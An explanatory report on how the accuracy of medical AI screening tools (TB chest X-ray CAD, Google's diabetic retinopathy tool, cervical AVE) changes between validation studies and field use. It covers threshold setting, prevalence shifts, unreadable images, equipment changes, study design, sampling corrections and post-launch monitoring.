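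By then the team had enough Xpert results to look at the people just above the threshold. Among those who scored 28 to 31, 7 of 473 samples (1.5%) were positive, compared with 15.2% for everyone above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 32 would have saved 402 of 2,218 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases, so the team did that in July 2023. The manufacturer's threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%).

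The project expanded laboratory capacity by buying two more Xpert machines and hiring technicians. Staff still wanted to avoid a backlog, because people in the district move often and a patient may have left by the time a late result arrives. A lower threshold can therefore find more patients but also lose some if the extra tests delay results.

Software set to match the radiologists' referral rate may not refer the same people. Suppose 40 of 1,000 people have TB, and radiologists refer 350, including 34 of the 40. A threshold that also refers 350 might catch 39 of the 40 or only 24. Either way the referral rate would be 35%, so the team would have no reason to change the threshold. Even if the software flagged every case the radiologists had caught, nobody would know about cases that both had missed.

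The Xpert results collected later do not solve this, because they come almost entirely from people above the threshold. While the threshold was 28, the team screened 7,994 people and found TB in 392 of the 2,608 it referred because of their scores. If 0.5% of the other 5,386 people had TB, the software found 94% of all cases. If 1.5% did, the rate just above the threshold, it found 83%. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97%, but those figures can include only people who had an Xpert test.

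### Automatic adjustment to a different prevalence

Some researchers have tried to have the software adjust itself to each new place. The standard method comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It requires software whose scores are true probabilities for the population that supplied its training data. Let *s* be a person's score, *p* the prevalence in the training data and *p′* the prevalence in the new place. Then:

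- New odds of disease = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) × [*p′* ÷ (1 − *p′*)] ÷ [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

If half of the people in the training data were ill, the same scores mean very different things elsewhere:

| Score | Chance of disease where 20% are ill | Chance of disease where 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 50% |

A programme usually does not know the local prevalence, so the method estimates it from the scores, without any sputum tests:

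1. Start with the prevalence in the training data.
2. Use the formula to convert everyone's score into a chance of disease.
3. Average those chances over everyone screened to get a new estimate of prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to medical images in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. Across 30 classification tasks, adjusting the software to an estimate of the local prevalence led to better decisions than leaving it unchanged, and the adjustment required no newly labelled images.

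The method assumes that only the share of ill people has changed. The scores of ill people and of healthy people must each be distributed as they were in the training data. If anything else shifts the scores, the method wrongly treats the shift as a change in prevalence.

The Vietnamese X-rays show how badly this method can fail. A simplified form of it estimates prevalence by comparing the share of people flagged with the share expected from the tool's sensitivity and specificity. At a threshold of 0.217, the old version of Lunit flagged 58% of the people, which implies the correct prevalence of 10%. The new version flagged 79% of the same people, which implies a prevalence of 68% if the old sensitivity and specificity are used. A program that relied on this estimate would lower its threshold and send still more people for sputum tests.

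Scarred lungs would cause the same error in a district with many former TB patients. Mild disease would cause the opposite error if it made ill people score lower than expected. The method would then underestimate prevalence and raise the threshold, so the programme would miss even more of the mild cases.

Even when only prevalence changes, a programme may not need the adjustment. Sensitivity at a given threshold stays the same, so a programme that wants to catch 90% of cases should keep its threshold. Adjustment helps a programme that wants a steady yield, such as one positive result for every 50 tests. The adjustment also requires scores that are probabilities, which the scores from TB products are not. A programme would have to convert them using its own Xpert results, and with those results it could choose a threshold directly.

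### Separate thresholds by age and sex

The same score can correspond to different probabilities of TB in different groups, but a single threshold applies to everyone. In the Ugandan tents, 1.2% of the men screened and 0.3% of the women tested positive for TB. Older people had more abnormal X-rays but no more TB. Sung and colleagues therefore calculated the score for each group at which 2% of people would have a positive Xpert result.

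| Group | Score at which 2% test positive |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

With these four thresholds, sensitivity was 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold with the same specificity. If 500 of 50,000 people had TB, the programme would find nine or ten more cases with the same number of false alarms. Asking for age and sex costs nothing, so even a small gain could be worthwhile.

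However, the true gain may be smaller, because Sung and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured their effect on the same people, which tends to favour the more flexible rule. The difference was barely significant, and it was not significant when they set the thresholds at 1% or included the first months of the study. Separate thresholds by age alone did not reliably help. The gain is small partly because three of the four thresholds are nearly the same.

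The rule also moves tests away from older women, who would need a score of 0.89 to qualify. That gives the most cases per test, but a woman of 50 with TB and a score of 0.7 would go home without a test, while a man of the same age and score would get one. In several studies, software already misses more TB in women than in men. Chen, Pan and colleagues cite one in which CAD4TB detected 98% of cases in men and 88% in women. A programme that wanted equal sensitivity would have to lower the threshold for women and accept more tests per case. Choosing between equal sensitivity and the most cases per test is a decision about fairness that accuracy data cannot settle.

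Separate thresholds help least in groups where the software is poor at telling people with TB from people without it. In the South African comparison, qXR needed a threshold of 0.34 to catch 90% of cases among people who had had TB before, and 0.14 among everyone else. At those thresholds, specificity was still only 33% in the first group, against 66% in the second. Worodria and colleagues found that thresholds fitted to each population reduced the differences between countries and groups, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, and people with previous TB.

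## Unreadable images, different equipment and clinic routines

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the software returns no score, which can happen when photographs are blurred or connections fail. A new camera can also produce images unlike any in the training data. Even a correct score doesn't benefit a patient who never gets the next test. Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy has the fullest public record of these problems, because researchers have tested it at every stage from stored images to routine use on more than 600,000 people.

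### Google's retinal tool on stored images, 2016–2019

The tool, now called ARDA, grades a photograph of the retina as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative retinopathy. In the proliferative stage, fragile new blood vessels grow. It also looks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool's developers used more than 130,000 images, and lists the results of every earlier study.

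The first published test, in 2016, used 9,963 stored images from 4,997 American patients. For disease that needs referral, the software had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1% at one threshold, and 97.5% and 93.4% at a more sensitive one. Results on 1,748 French images were almost as good. A prospective study of 3,049 patients in India, published in 2019, found sensitivities of 89% to 93% and specificities of 92% to 98% for moderate or worse retinopathy, depending on the site and the version of the software.

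A larger test used images from Thailand, which has about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses and technicians grade many of its screening photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the software on stored images from all 13 of the country's health regions. On 25,326 images, the software detected 96.8% of moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 73.4% for the local graders. Its specificity was 95.6%, compared with 98.0% for the graders.

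Those 25,326 images remained after the team dropped 4,595 others, about 15% of the total, because the software, the local grader or both could not grade them. The team also excluded images that showed other retinal diseases, and it acknowledges that these exclusions may have inflated the software's performance.

The reference standard also favoured the software. A panel of retina specialists mostly reviewed images on which the software and the local grader disagreed, and the study treated the shared answer as correct for the rest. When the panel checked a random 5% of the agreed images, it disagreed with the shared answer on 3.8% of them. Applying that error rate to all the unchecked images lowers the software's sensitivity to 86.2% and the local graders' to 61.1%. The fall is large because most of the agreed images looked healthy, and a small error rate among some 20,000 of them adds hundreds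 of missed cases to the roughly 3,000 already known.

### Eleven Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's researchers next watched nurses use the tool, visiting 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. Before the tool arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the apparently normal images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. They usually got answers one or two weeks later. The software was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes.

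The nurses hoped to learn from the AI tool. Several also wanted to use its results to back up their own readings, because doctors dismissed those readings; one nurse said, "They don't believe us."

Google's eye-screening software rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in clinics, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, but nurses often worked in bad light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses who were sure an eye was healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing the photograph to get it accepted.

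Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At one photograph per eye, a nurse who did nothing but upload could handle only 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse said her clinic had screened 10 people in the first two hours, while patients had been waiting since six in the morning.

The software's sensitivity and specificity on the images it accepted could still have been as high as in 2016. The clinics lost accuracy in the fourth sense described at the start of this report, because many patients had no usable result.

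During the study, Google's team stopped automatically referring patients whose images were unreadable. Eye specialists instead reviewed those images together with the patients' medical records. Beede (2020) says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The tool also helped some staff, including a nurse who used it to screen 1,000 patients on her own.

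### From a prospective study to routine use in India

The observers worked alongside a prospective accuracy study, which ran at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients who got the software's result immediately. For vision-threatening disease, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema, the software was right 94.7% of the time. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who re-read every image as a safety check. Specificity was about 95% for both.

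The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all, and people already diagnosed with vision-threatening disease. It referred 31.5% of the patients, some of them because of unreadable images or poor eyesight.

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a large eye-care provider in southern India, has used the tool since 2019 in vision centres, diabetes clinics and hospitals. Brant and colleagues randomly sampled images about once a quarter until July 2023, collecting 4,537 images from as many patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each one. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded the four severe cases it missed as moderate, which also leads to a referral, so all 146 people with severe disease would have received one. With 146 cases, the true rate of missed referrals could still be up to about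 2.5%.

| Stage | Patients | Disease to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored American images, 2016 | 4,997 | Needs referral | 90.3% or 97.5% | 98.1% or 93.4% |
| Stored Thai images, 2019 | 7,517 | Moderate or worse | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Thai primary care, 2018–2020 | 7,651 | Vision-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Routine use in India, 2019–2023 | 4,537 sampled | Vision-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |
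| Routine use in India, 2019–2023 | 4,537 sampled | Severe or proliferative | 97.0% | 96.4% |

The rows cover different severities of disease, and severe retinopathy is easier to see than moderate retinopathy. The two rows for vision-threatening disease are the fairest comparison, and they show no loss between a supervised study and routine use. Another Thai study in Brant and colleagues' list followed patients over two rounds of screening. Sensitivity fell from 95.0% in the first round to 90.1% in the second, perhaps because the first round had already removed many people with obvious disease.

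The good results in India depended on what staff did when a photograph was unreadable. They took up to three photographs per eye and, if none was readable, gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried again. The programme referred anyone whose image still could not be graded. At the vision centres, an ophthalmologist also reviewed cases remotely. Not every programme can use drops this way. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports that field workers in community camps in poorer countries do not routinely widen pupils, because policies restrict it.

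In the Indian sample, 20.9% of images were unreadable, about the same proportion as in the Thai clinics. Judged on the sampled images alone, at least 36% of patients met the programme's rule for referral, more than half of them because of an unreadable image. It is unclear how many of these patients had a readable photograph after a second attempt.

Slow internet connections also remain a problem. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, list them among the difficulties that had no validated solution. Another product, Medios-AI, avoids the internet by running entirely on a phone-based camera, and it did well in a prospective study in Pune, India, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma and AMD*.

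The Indian study included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some hard cases. Several of its authors worked for Google or its sister company Verily. Published figures from routine use are unusual, however, and Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report of such figures for an AI product in eye care.

### Counting the images without a result

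Developers partly control how many images go unread, because they set a threshold for image quality as well as one for disease. Brant and colleagues explain that ARDA's quality threshold is strict to protect grading accuracy. The software could not grade 20.9% of the sampled images, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists.

Suppose 100 people have retinopathy, 80 with clear photographs and 20 with blurred ones. The software detects 76 of the 80 and would detect 12 of the 20. If it grades everyone, its sensitivity is 88%. If it rejects the blurred images and the study leaves them out, its measured sensitivity is 95%, although the software has not improved. A clinic that sends the 20 people home finds 76 cases instead of 88, while one that refers them all finds 96 if they all attend.

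By the same calculation, four misses in India at 97.0% sensitivity imply that the software graded about 134 people with severe or proliferative disease. The ophthalmologists found 146, so the software gave no result for about 12 of them. The table covers the 3,941 people whose images the ophthalmologists could grade, on the assumption that the software graded none of the others.

| Images the software could not read | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
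|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 97% | 96% | 51% |
| Counted as missed | 89% | 97% | 51% |
| Counted as referred | 97% | 88% | 23% |

Counting unreadable images as referrals matches Aravind's rule and preserves sensitivity, but fewer than one in four of these referrals would have severe disease, compared with half in the published figures. Some of the others would have milder disease that a specialist should still see. Counting unreadable images as missed is more accurate for a clinic whose patients cannot afford a second trip.

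The other 596 people had images that the ophthalmologists could not read either. If 3.7% of them had severe disease, the same share as in the rest of the sample, there were another 22 cases. Sensitivity across the whole sample would then be 77% if unreadable images are counted as missed, and 98% if they are counted as referred. The real number of cases may be higher, because advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding inside the eye that blurs the photograph.

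The calculation for the Thai stored images is rougher. The team dropped 15% of them. If the software could have read none of these, and disease was as common in them as in the rest, counting the diseased ones as missed lowers its sensitivity from 96.8% to 82%.

Unreadable images are also much more common among older patients. In India, the software rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. Brant and colleagues suspect the causes were clouding inside the eye and pupils that did not widen fully. People over 60 made up a third of the sample but more than half of those without a result, so if every patient with an unreadable image is referred, older people make a disproportionate share of the extra journeys.

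### New equipment and learned shortcuts

Software can also score every image and still do badly because the equipment has changed. It learns any pattern that separates ill from healthy people in its training images. Suppose a hospital X-rays its TB patients in bed with a portable machine and healthy job applicants with a fixed one. The contrast of the image, or the lettering in its corner, then predicts TB as well as a cavity in the lung does. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut fails at a hospital with a different machine, but internal validation does not reveal this because the shortcut still works on held-back images from the original hospital.

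*Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* examines software meant to tell drug-resistant TB from other TB. The software's AUC stayed above 0.60 even after the researchers severely corrupted the X-rays, which suggests that it was using something other than the state of the lungs. It performed poorly on X-rays from a country left out of training. Adding the known location of TB damage to the training raised the AUC there to 0.68, which is still poor.

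*Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray* (Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from a hospital collection in Shenzhen, China. The collection holds 662 images, about half of them showing TB. The network's AUC fell from 0.85 on images held back from that collection to 0.71 on 112,120 X-rays from a research hospital in the United States.

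New equipment may explain only part of the fall, because the task changed too. The American labels recorded 14 kinds of chest abnormality, and none of them was TB, so a correct low TB score for someone with an enlarged heart counted against the software. The Shenzhen figure is also uncertain. It comes from about 66 images, and the true AUC could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.94. The study therefore shows that the software did not transfer, but it cannot show how much of the loss came from the equipment.

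Research on TB software still relies on the same small collection of chest X-rays from Shenzhen. Qin, Hu and Jing (2026), in *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray*, trained nine networks on it and used one other public collection for external testing.

Some changes in how staff capture an image have little effect on accuracy. *CheXpedition* (2020) tested the ten best models from a large chest X-ray contest on photographs of X-rays instead of the original files. Their average AUC was 0.916 on the photographs and 0.924 on the originals.

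Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, built models that matched dermatologists at telling melanoma from harmless moles. They then gave one model several photographs of each mole or melanoma, taken at the same clinic visit, and its answer changed between photographs for 24 of 79 (30%). Rotating or flipping an image, or changing its brightness or contrast, produced wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of cases, depending on the test set, even though the team had included such changes in the training data.

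Retinal screening programmes in rich countries mostly use fixed table-top cameras and widen patients' pupils. Field workers elsewhere often use handheld cameras and photograph undilated eyes, which reduces the share of readable images by about 20%, according to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. In the same study, software developed on dilated eyes had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 86% for disease needing referral when it was run on such community photographs.

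Training on images like those taken in the field appears to recover much of the lost accuracy. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes software trained on photographs of 9,778 people, taken by non-technical field workers with handheld cameras at 20 sites across India. Sensitivity was 94% and specificity 96%. These figures come from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on part of a dataset and test on the rest, and the team chose the threshold using its own data. Both choices tend to inflate results, though probably not by 22 points of sensitivity.

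### Cervical images and a new phone

Cervical cancer kills about 300,000 people a year, roughly 90% of them in low-resource settings. Nurses there often look for precancer by wiping the cervix with dilute acetic acid and inspecting it, a method with mediocre accuracy. Automated visual evaluation (AVE) is software that grades a photograph of the cervix as normal, indeterminate, or precancer/cancer.

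*Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* (Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of AVE on new images taken with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand. That version had been developed on 17,013 images from 9,462 women, taken with specialised cervical cameras and ordinary digital cameras.

| Test images | AUC, normal against the rest | AUC, precancer or cancer against the rest |
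|---|---|---|
| Original types of camera | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| New phone, software unchanged | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| New phone in Bolivia, after training with phone images from the other five countries | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The unchanged software classified no woman as normal from the phone images, so it would have been useless for screening because every woman would have needed further assessment. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the device mattered more than the country, partly because the software represented images from the same phone similarly wherever staff had taken them.

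However, the women differed as well as the camera. Most of those in the phone group had already tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, or had an abnormal visual inspection, so many of the healthy ones may have been harder to identify as healthy. Adding phone images to the training data also added examples of these women, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the camera alone. In Bolivia, the retrained software nearly regained its original AUC for precancer but not for normal results.

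Retraining needed few new cases. Ahmed and colleagues added phone images from 26 women with precancer or cancer and twice as many women in each of the other two groups. The software then mistook normal for precancer, or the reverse, for 4.0% of the women in a held-back phone set. It still classified about 8% of precancers as normal. These data may also contain a shortcut. Every Brazilian woman had confirmed precancer or cancer, so a retrained model could get Brazilian images right just by recognising the Brazilian clinic.

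The size of the loss between cameras varies. *Deep Learning Diagnostic Classification of Cervical Images to Augment Colposcopic Impression* reports an AUC of 0.75 within one dataset and 0.70 across camera types, although that model was less accurate to begin with. In Zambia, researchers avoided the problem by developing the software on the phones that clinics would use. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* covers 8,204 women at eight public health facilities and reports an AUC of 0.91 in internal validation. A health service that later buys a different phone would have to test the software again.

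Newer projects try to catch poor images before the software grades them. Duke GWHT, a women's health technology group at Duke University, found that blur and shadow made cervical screening AI give inconsistent results, and is building a check that tells staff when to retake an image or move the device. Another approach is to train staff, as in the Indian study *Bringing Cervical Cancer Screening Closer to Women* (2026), where nurses at primary health centres had a month of supervised practice after at least a year of using the same camera without AI.

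A 2026 review, *Clinical Impact of HPV Self-Sampling and Molecular Biomarkers on Cervical Cancer Screening*, calls the latest form of AVE promising, including in low-resource settings, but notes that nobody had yet reported a prospective comparison within an organised screening programme.

### From a flag to treatment

A screening programme exists to get ill people treated, so its own sensitivity is the share of ill people who come for screening and end up on treatment. Multiplying the shares who get through each step gives an estimate. The next table follows 100 people with TB. The sputum figure is close to the one in Uganda, and the Xpert figure is within the range in the African surveys. The other figures are assumptions for illustration.

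| Step | Share who get through | People left, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags their X-ray | 90% | 90 |
| They give sputum that produces a valid result | 90% | 81 |
| Xpert detects the TB | 70% | 57 |
| The result reaches them | 90% | 51 |
| They start treatment | 90% | 46 |

A programme using software with 90% sensitivity would treat 46% of the people with TB who came for screening. Perfect software would raise this to 51%. Keeping the original software but improving the laboratory step from 70% to 85%, for example by testing a second sputum sample, would raise it to 56%.

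Each share has to describe the people who got through the previous step. Multiplying averages for everyone with TB gives too low an answer, because advanced disease is easier to detect at several steps. Suppose half of the 100 people have advanced TB, which the software flags 98% of the time and Xpert detects 95% of the time, and half have early TB, for which the figures are 70% and 35%. The averages are 84% and 65%, which multiply to 55%, but 59 of the 100 would get through both steps, 47 of them with advanced disease.

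The steps also affect one another. Lowering qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 in the Ugandan example almost triples the number of people who need a sputum test. Suppose this raises the software's sensitivity from 80% to 90%, but the laboratory falls behind and the share of people who receive their result drops from 90% to 80%. Multiplying the two percentages gives 72% in both cases, so the programme would pay for nearly three times as many tests without treating more people.

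Staff routines determine several of these shares. Carnimeo's *Implementing computer-aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026) draws on interviews with staff and residents during the Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila. Staff said CAD let them screen more people and streamlined their work, but the change in roles was hard at first. They stressed the importance of training, technical support and infrastructure planned around the software's limits.

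For eye disease, the weakest step may be getting patients to a specialist. Brant and colleagues estimate that the tool has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative retinopathy since 2019, but they do not report how many of them reached an ophthalmologist or had treatment. Eyewire's trade news report *Study reports high sensitivity in diabetic retinopathy screening* states, without giving a source, that in many countries fewer than 10% of the patients whom primary care doctors refer complete a full eye examination. Even at 50%, a tool that refers every severe case would get only half of them examined.

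An immediate result might persuade more patients to see a specialist, since a nurse can explain it while they are still in the clinic. Yuan and Lee call that advantage "implied but unproven". They add that in a poorer country, even patients who follow the advice may not be able to get specialist care.

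## Study designs that predict performance in the field

Programmes can catch most of these problems before they harm many patients, but rarely with a single study. To get accuracy figures that hold in the field, researchers need to recruit the right participants, keep the software version and threshold fixed, and give confirmatory tests to some of the people who test negative. Programmes then need to check whether the tool works with local equipment and staff, which costs much less than measuring accuracy.

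### Whom to enrol and what to fix beforehand

The best protection against the spectrum effect is to enrol every eligible person, in order of arrival, at the kind of place where the programme will run. If staff pick participants, they may favour people who look ill or cough up sputum easily. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021), a toolkit for TB programmes that have already decided to use CAD, gives the example of a mobile van in a poor urban area. Everyone invited to the van gets an X-ray and an Xpert test, whatever the X-ray shows. The toolkit recommends separate studies for populations that differ a lot, such as patients in a city hospital, miners and rural villagers.

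The toolkit also accepts a case-control design, which can use stored X-rays and needs as few as 276 people. It warns that such a sample may not represent the people the programme will screen. For village screening, it suggests taking cases from a recent prevalence survey, because clinic records mostly contain advanced cases.

Researchers should also record the software version, the threshold and the subgroups they plan to analyse before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick the threshold that suits their own data, or attribute one version's accuracy to another. The Zambian study, which found lower sensitivity in people with HIV, used a threshold set in advance, according to Chen, Pan and colleagues, so its figures are a fair guide to what a similar clinic would see.

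WHO's 2024 draft rules would require manufacturers to list every version of their tool that appears in their evidence, with what changed, why, and which tests they ran on it. A manufacturer that relies on results from an older version would have to explain why those results still apply. A programme can ask its supplier for the same list.

A programme that sets its own threshold should choose it on one group of patients and check it on the next group. The online calculator in WHO's toolkit uses a single dataset to calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold, so the figures for the chosen threshold will tend to be slightly too high. The calculator also estimates the missed cases and the cost per case found at each threshold, once the user enters the population, the prevalence and the price of a test.

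Local calibration helps a programme avoid copying a threshold that does not suit its population, and shows how many cases a higher threshold would miss. In a study that Chen, Pan and colleagues cite, raising the CAD4TB threshold from 50 to 70 among people with diabetes reduced the number of Xpert tests but missed 20 of 74 TB cases. A programme with too few confirmed cases for a calibration study can set its first threshold to match its laboratory's testing capacity, as the team in Manila did, and adjust it as results come in.

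### How many people a study needs

The number of people with the disease determines how precisely a study can estimate sensitivity. If *Se* is the expected sensitivity and *n* the number of people with the disease, the usual margin of error is:

- Margin = 1.96 × √[*Se* × (1 − *Se*) ÷ *n*]

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 139 (the toolkit rounds it to 138). At 1% prevalence, a team has to test about 13,900 people to find that many. The next table shows how the testing burden changes with prevalence, assuming, as the toolkit does, that each Xpert test costs US$13 and a site runs 10 tests a day on 20 days a month.

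| Prevalence | People to test | Cost of tests | Months at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,800 | $361,400 | 139 |
| 1% | 13,900 | $180,700 | 70 |
| 5% | 2,780 | $36,140 | 14 |
| 10% | 1,390 | $18,070 | 7 |
| 20% | 695 | $9,035 | 3.5 |

A study that takes a few months in a triage clinic takes one site almost six years in a village. This difference may help explain why so much evidence on CAD comes from people with symptoms. According to the toolkit, testing everyone may cost too much where prevalence is below 1%.

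Even with 139 cases, if the software flags 125 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 94%. Narrowing the margin to 2 percentage points either way would take 864 cases, or 86,400 people at 1% prevalence. The study also needs to enrol more people because some cannot produce sputum. If 10% of participants have no valid result, as in Uganda, the team has to enrol about 15,400 people to get 13,900 results.

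### Testing a sample of the people the software clears

Most of those 13,900 tests go to people the software did not flag. If the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it flags 1,501 people, of whom 125 have TB, and clears 12,399, of whom 14 have TB. A team can avoid most of the tests by confirming everyone flagged and a random sample of the rest. If the team tests one in ten of the people the software cleared, it counts each case found there as ten. This weighting is called the Begg and Greenes correction.

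A computer should randomly select the people to be tested, so that they are typical of those not tested, as the correction requires. Random selection does not ensure this when people refuse or cannot produce sputum.

The drawback is that the missed cases become harder to count. If the team tests a share *f* of the people the software cleared, the margin of error grows by a factor of √[(1 − *Se*) + *Se* ÷ *f*]:

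| Share of cleared people tested | Confirmatory tests | Cost at $13 each | Margin on a sensitivity of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13,900 | $180,700 | ±5 points |
| One in two | 7,700 | $100,100 | ±7 points |
| One in four | 4,600 | $59,800 | ±10 points |
| One in ten | 2,740 | $35,600 | ±15 points |

If the team tests a random one in ten of the people the tool screened negative, it saves 80% of the tests but expects to find only one or two of the 14 missed cases. There is about a one-in-four chance that it finds none and calculates a sensitivity of 100%. To restore a margin of error of 5 percentage points, it would have to screen about 126,000 people and use 25,000 tests, more than testing everyone in the smaller study would take. Simple random sampling is therefore useful for getting a rough estimate with few tests.

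Teams can narrow the margin of error by giving people who score just below the threshold a higher chance of selection, because they are more likely to have TB than people who score near zero. Suppose 10 of the 14 missed cases are among the 2,000 people just below the threshold. Testing 65% of these 2,000 and one in six of the others takes about 4,530 tests and gives a margin of 8 points, compared with 10 points for a similar number of tests spread evenly. Each case then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

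The team would know specificity to within a percentage point under any of these plans, so a small sample is enough if a programme mainly needs to predict its laboratory's workload.

### Counting every person and every failure

Researchers should account for everyone they enrolled, including people with unreadable images, no sputum or no result. They should report accuracy twice, once counting people with unreadable images as missed and once counting them as referred.

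Automatic records make the failures easier to count. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard record for each use of a medical AI tool. It stores the version, the inputs, the output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. The system opens the record when the software starts, so it can register a crash or failed upload even if no result appears. To limit storage, a clinic can keep detailed records for only a sample of uses.

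### Silent running, staged rollout and monitoring

In silent running, also called shadow running, the software scores every image, but staff do not see the scores and care does not change. The screening programme can measure how many images the software rejects, how long each result takes and how many people it would flag, then compare those figures with the validation study and fix problems before any patient depends on the results. Silent running is also the safest way to introduce an update, because the programme can first check that the laboratory could handle the change in referrals.

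A silent run is limited as an accuracy study because clinicians still decide who gets sputum tests. It also cannot show how nurses react to a result they disagree with or whether patients make a second trip. Testing these requires using the tool in real patients' care.

A staged rollout starts the tool in a few clinics and adds others over time. If the programme chooses the order at random, it can compare clinics that have the tool with clinics still waiting for it during the same months. This avoids the weakness of a comparison with the previous year, such as the one in Chhattisgarh. A staged rollout also limits the number of patients affected if the threshold is wrong.

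Monitoring has to continue after launch because the people being screened, the staff and the software all change. Chen, Pan and colleagues report that a study in Vietnam's district health facilities found that agreement between CAD and human readers changed over time, along with staff training and referral practices. For programmes with little money, they suggest logging software versions, tracking the number of referrals, periodically testing a random sample of cleared people, and deciding in advance what results would trigger action.

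The sample of people the software clears can be small. A programme that screens 24,000 people a year at 1% prevalence, using the same tool as before, could test 100 cleared people a month for about $15,600 a year. If the software still detects 90% of cases, the programme should find one or two people with TB among the 1,200 it tests. If it now detects only 50%, the programme should find about seven. Without the sample, the programme would see only that it was finding fewer cases, and might conclude that TB had become rarer.

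Monitoring also finds failures that no one thought to look for. At the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to study a warning system for intensive care. Among 212 patients, 16.5% of the alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms. The records also showed a more dangerous problem: the predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory result got older, even in patients who got worse within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside could not have noticed this, because the system gave no alarm.

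### What STARD-AI and WHO ask for

In 2025, Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI, which extends STARD, the standard reporting checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, to diagnostic AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for researchers in dental imaging, says the additions cover where the data came from, how people labelled them, how the software processed them, testing on outside data and fairness between groups. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, says that papers frequently leave out how researchers chose the threshold, handled missing data or measured uncertainty.

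A reporting checklist tells readers more about a study but cannot make a poorly designed study good. Researchers could test only flagged people for TB and still follow STARD-AI closely, as long as they reported this clearly. Noori and colleagues note that STARD-AI and similar checklists do not cover continuous monitoring after launch. Another review, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, notes that STARD-AI's length may put researchers off and that its effect depends on whether journals and regulators adopt it.

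WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) is a policy statement that covers specific computer-aided detection (CAD) products. In 2024, WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND, a Geneva non-profit that works on diagnostic tests, assessed it on an independent platform. A WHO advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025, and six products met the standards, according to the announcement that EATG reposted. The statement gives separate results for community screening and for screening in health facilities, so buyers can look up the setting closer to their own. WHO does not yet recommend CAD for people under 15.

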